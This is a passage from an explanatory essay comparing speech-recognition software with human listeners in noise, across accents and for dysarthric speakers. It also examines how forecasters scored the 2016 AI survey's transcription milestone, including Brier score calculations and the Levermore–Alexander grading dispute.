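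Dutch recordings from noisy public buildings gave similar results. De Groot, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Semi-spontaneous Dutch Speech Dataset for Speech Enhancement and Speech Recognition*, recorded 80 speakers and tested eight current recognisers. Five had error rates below 22%. Cleaning up the sound with other software first did not help.

### Which speakers software still understands poorly

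*Back to Basics* (2026) describes large, uneven drops in accuracy on speech from children, older adults and people with non-native accents. Most training recordings come from working-age adults with fairly standard accents. Children have higher voices and less regular rhythms, and older people may speak more quietly or hoarsely.

Even speakers who seem alike can get very different results. Loakes describes a test of Amazon's recogniser on clear recordings of 99 people with the same British accent. The error rate ranged from 11% for the easiest speaker to 33% for the hardest. Speaking speed was the only feature of speech the researchers measured that predicted the errors.

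Some of the hardest speech to transcribe comes from people with dysarthria, a condition in which weak or poorly controlled muscles make speech unclear. In *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech*, Zhang, de Groot and colleagues (2026) tested human listeners and three standard systems, including Whisper and Chirp 3, on recordings of one severely affected person. The listeners and all three systems had average error rates above 70%. When the researchers trained models further on that person's voice, the models made fewer errors than the listeners, but their error rates were still above 23%.

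A similar experiment with a Czech speaker shows that human accuracy depends on who is listening. In *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026), eight strangers transcribed 25 utterances and made more errors than there were characters in the correct text. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged a character error rate of 71%. The best assistant, who already had a good idea of what the speaker was likely to say, had a rate of 42% and also beat a model the researchers had built for this speaker.

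### Equal error rates, different mistakes

Suppose a doctor says "take two tablets in the morning and one at night", which is ten words. A listener who misses the end writes "take two tablets in the morning and one". A recogniser writes "take ten tablets in the morning and one at noon". Both transcripts have two errors, a word error rate of 20%. A reader may notice that the first is incomplete, but the second is a complete sentence that gives a dangerous instruction.

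Real transcripts differ in much the same way. According to the University of Zurich, Patman and Chodroff's listeners tended to write fragments when they couldn't hear a whole sentence. In the hardest conditions, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish, which is easy to spot. Whisper's sentences were usually complete and grammatical, but when it missed something, it tended to invent text that was entirely wrong. Kim and colleagues also found that Whisper's answers differed substantially from the listeners', especially in heavier noise, even though it was at least as accurate as they were.

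A hallucination, in engineers' terms, is fluent text that nobody said. Users can accidentally make the problem worse. Whisper has no setting for keeping words such as "um" in a transcript, so people sometimes give it a written prompt that encourages it to include them. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* warns that this often makes Whisper add words or expressions that aren't in the recording.

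The Arabic experiment gives some idea of how often software adds words in noise. Whisper's average insertion rate was 19%, compared with 6% for sighted listeners, while its deletion rate was 7% and theirs was 19%. The insertion rate is an imperfect measure of hallucination because it can include harmless repeated words and miss invented words that the scoring method matches to real ones and counts as substitutions. Still, it suggests that Whisper is much more likely than a person to write something when speech is unclear.

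## How people who graded the survey judged the forecast

In early 2023, two people separately checked which of the 2016 survey's 32 tasks AI could do. This was about a year before the first of the Whisper listening experiments described above came out. Patrick Levermore, of the think tank Rethink Priorities, counted transcription as achieved. Scott Alexander planned to count it as not achieved but changed his mind, and his published essay contains both answers.

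In an earlier, stricter count, Zhang and colleagues found that AI had achieved only two of the 2016 milestones, poker and Atari games, by January 2022, while the respondents' forecasts implied about four. Transcription did not count as achieved, but OpenAI had not yet released Whisper.

### Levermore's method and score

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, used the median answers to the fixed-probabilities form of the question. He counted 6.5 years since the survey. "Feasible" meant that a top lab could do the task in under a year, so he reasoned that labs should already have built anything that was feasible 5.5 years after the survey. He therefore compared the forecasts for 5.5 years with what labs had publicly achieved by February 2023. He judged that AI had done ten of the tasks (90% confidence interval 7 to 15) and estimated that the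 respondents had expected about nine.

He then calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of how far a set of probabilities was from what happened. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The 2016 respondents scored 0.21, and Levermore concluded that they had done "a fairly good job". A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Someone who picks at random between 10%, 50% and 90%, the three probabilities the survey used, averages about 0.36.

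That seems a little generous. Someone who gave every task a 28% chance, and so also expected nine successes, would have scored 0.22. The respondents got the total roughly right, but they scored barely better than someone with no idea which tasks would come first. Part of the reason is that Levermore interpreted the forecasts harshly, as the transcription forecast shows.

### What the verdict on transcription changes

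Levermore rounded each forecast down to the last of the three probabilities it had reached, or up to 10% if it hadn't reached any, rather than estimating a probability for the exact cutoff. The median for transcription was 10% at 5 years and 50% at 10 years, so at 5.5 years he counted it as 10%. The squared error is (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, if AI had achieved the task, and 0.01 if it hadn't. Averaged over 32 tasks, the difference is 0.025, so changing the verdict to "not achieved" would improve the overall score from 0.21 to 0.19.

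A changed verdict on another task had exactly this effect in the other direction. Levermore originally published a score of 0.19. Two days later, in response to comments, he changed Starcraft to not achieved and explaining a computer's moves in a game to achieved. The Starcraft change didn't affect the score, because he had counted its forecast as 50%, which gives an error of 0.25 either way. The whole increase in the score came from the explanation task, which had the same 10% and 50% dates as transcription.

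Levermore acknowledges that rounding down unfairly penalises the respondents. The curves fitted to the medians earlier, one for each form of the question, show by how much:

| Reading of the transcription forecast at 5.5 years | Probability | Squared error if achieved | Squared error if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levermore's rounding | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Curve through the fixed-probabilities medians | 18% | 0.67 | 0.03 |
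| Curve through the fixed-years medians | 28% | 0.52 | 0.08 |

If someone repeated the exercise with the same rule, the transcription forecast would still count as 10% until mid-2027, eleven years after the survey. After that it would count as 50%, and the verdict on whether AI had reached the milestone would no longer affect the score.

Levermore's main conclusion doesn't depend on how transcription is judged. He also calculated what the respondents would have scored if they had expected every task 1.2 or 1.5 times sooner or later. All four alternatives did worse, at 0.24 to 0.29. His rounding rule puts transcription at 10% in every version, so a different verdict on it would shift all the scores equally without changing their order.

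He made one mistake about transcription, in a footnote on the two forms of the question. From a sample of ten tasks, he listed transcription among five for which people gave later forecasts in the fixed-years form, but the results AI Impacts published show that they gave earlier ones for transcription. With that corrected, four of the ten tasks had later forecasts in the fixed-years form, three had earlier ones and three had the same. This somewhat strengthens his point that the fixed-years form does not consistently produce later forecasts. The mistake didn't affect his Brier score, because he used only the fixed-probabilities answers.

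### The argument over the human standard

Alexander, who was working on a similar project, compared verdicts with Levermore in the comments under the post. Alexander planned to count transcription as not achieved, citing Beaver's column on human parity. He thought the question required software to match the best human transcriptionists, and wrote that "right now they don't seem close".

Levermore replied that the survey's standard was only a "typical human". He agreed that software was not quite as good as the best transcriptionists, but said OpenAI had found Whisper very close to professional services. He argued that if Whisper was about as good as professionals, it was very likely as good as an ordinary person. Alexander answered that he had misremembered the question, and accepted the verdict.

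Levermore was right about the wording, and Beaver's column offers little support for the other side because it has no human scores. Alexander had also acknowledged that top labs might match human transcription with a year of work. He meant this as a minor qualification, but it is close to the survey's definition of feasible, so even by his stricter standard the answer was less clear than he suggested.

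But the question specifies varied accents and a noisy environment as well as a "typical human", and OpenAI hadn't designed its comparison with professionals to test either condition. An ordinary listener is easier to match than a professional on the same recording. Even so, software that matches professionals on fairly clear speech could still do worse than ordinary people in a loud café, because noise may reduce its accuracy more than theirs, as it did with Baidu's recogniser in 2015.

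A third commenter tested Whisper. On a recorded talk with a standard accent and little noise, it correctly wrote "Hyderabad" where YouTube's captions had "hyper bus and". It wrote "JC" for the name "Jacy", but the commenter thought a typical person would have made more mistakes overall. Noisy recordings with varied accents were "surprisingly hard" to find. On the one the commenter found, Whisper's transcript seemed worse than a typical person's, and they would have counted the task as not achieved, though close.

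This was the only argument in the exchange that addressed the conditions in the question. It was also very weak evidence, based on one person's impression of one recording, and nobody else transcribed the clip for comparison. People tend to overestimate how well a stranger would do on a recording they have already understood themselves, especially if they can replay it while reading a transcript. Still, Levermore had no better evidence on noise. He called the commenter's analysis reasonable but kept his own verdict, which was the opposite of the commenter's.

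"Probably achieved, but untested in noise" would have been a fair description given what was known in February 2023. The Brier score doesn't allow for this uncertainty because each task must be scored as 1 (achieved) or 0 (not achieved). A grader could instead assign, say, a 70% chance that the task had been achieved and take a weighted average of the two possible errors. For transcription, this gives 0.57 (0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.01).

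### Two answers in one essay

Alexander's essay on the surveys came out in June 2023. In its first table, which compares the 2016 forecasts with events, Alexander dates transcription to 2022, four years before the median forecast. The table includes the ten achievements on Levermore's list plus the high-school history essay, so it matches the position the two had reached in the comments.

The second table compares the same tasks with the 2022 forecasts, and the third shows how far the forecasts moved between the two surveys. Both list transcription as not achieved, although the first table lists it as achieved. The same is true of one other task, making a 3D model of a scene from a video, which the first table lists as achieved in 2021.

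Alexander doesn't explain the change. It's probably not a typing error, because he writes that nine events happened earlier than the 2022 respondents expected, and the second table lists nine achievements. Transcription and the 3D model would have brought the total to eleven. He describes the first table as his own best attempt at grading and later refers to three judges, so the later tables may follow the judges' verdicts. If so, at least some of the judges presumably thought that AI had not yet done the task. He may also have compiled the tables at different times.

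The choice affects how good the 2016 forecasts look. Alexander counts six milestones that came sooner than the respondents expected and six that came later, and concludes that the respondents had no consistent bias towards optimism or pessimism. Transcription and the 3D model are among the six early ones. If the verdicts in his later tables are used instead, four milestones came early and six late. That would suggest the respondents were slightly too optimistic, but with so few tasks the difference could easily be due to chance.

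Alexander's label for the task may have contributed to the confusion. It reads "Transcribe human speech in a variety of accents, as well as a human", which omits the word "typical" and any mention of noise. Levermore's table shortens it further, to "Transcribe as well as humans". Anyone grading from these labels has to guess the standard, and Alexander had already misremembered it once.

Levermore wrote in 2023 that he would probably update his scores in a year. He does not seem to have published an update, and no one else seems to have graded the transcription task between 2024 and 2026. All the published judgments therefore came before the experiments in which Whisper matched or beat human listeners in noise.

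### Why "feasible" is hard to grade

Graders can usually see only what labs have built and announced, not what they could have built, so they tend to undercount the tasks AI can do. The clearest case is Angry Birds, where the 2016 respondents expected AI to beat the best human players sooner than it did almost anything else on the list, but neither Levermore nor Alexander counted this as achieved. Zhang and colleagues point out that no large company had put effort into the game and that academic teams had won its annual competition in most years. The competition's organisers suspected that the problem really was too hard for current methods, and nobody can tell who is right without a serious attempt.

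A commenter asked Levermore how many more tasks labs could have done if they had tried. Levermore guessed they would have had a 40% to 50% chance of managing two out of Angry Birds, laundry, Go with limited practice and Atari with 20 minutes of training, but said he didn't put much weight on this.

Several of the richest companies in the world had worked on transcription for years and were selling products that could be tested, but the graders had no comparison between that software and ordinary people in the conditions the survey described. Zhang and colleagues had noticed the same gap for other language tasks, such as reading a passage aloud as well as a voice actor. They thought AI might already be able to do these tasks, but nobody had tested it.

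Judging by feasibility also makes dates uncertain. If Whisper met the standard when OpenAI released it in September 2022, the task was probably feasible by late 2021, since a lab that started then could have finished by the release date. It may have been feasible even earlier if a lab could have built something similar but didn't. Levermore allowed for this by using the forecasts for a date one year before his grading date. Alexander compared the forecast directly with the year of release, which makes the respondents look about a year more accurate on transcription than they were.

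### What a gradable question would have fixed

In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked when each milestone would be "achieved and made public", so that graders could check the forecasts more objectively. Graders therefore don't have to guess what labs could do in private. But the survey kept the description of the transcription task almost word for word, including the "typical human", so graders can still have the same arguments about it.

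The question would need much more detail to leave two graders little room to disagree. It could ask, for example, whether by 30 June 2026 a publicly available system will have a lower word error rate than the median of 100 adults on 1,000 new recordings. Half of the adults would be native speakers of English, none would be professional transcribers, and each would hear every recording twice through headphones. The recordings would cover ten named accents and be made in real cafés and railway stations, with the speech between one and ten times as powerful as the noise. A named organisation would run the test and publish its scoring rules in advance.

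Each of these details could change the answer, as replays did in Huisman's pilot test and the choice of listeners probably did for Flemish speech. Using the median adult stops a few very poor listeners from making the human standard too easy. The scoring rules would also have to set how much missing and invented words count.

The extra detail would have made the question harder to answer. Zhang and colleagues wanted milestones that were important, easy to understand and possible to check, but found that they couldn't always have all three. A respondent with four tasks to get through might not read a paragraph of test conditions carefully, and few machine learning researchers know how well people understand speech at a given noise level. The detail might not have made the answers more accurate, but graders could have settled the transcription forecast with an experiment.
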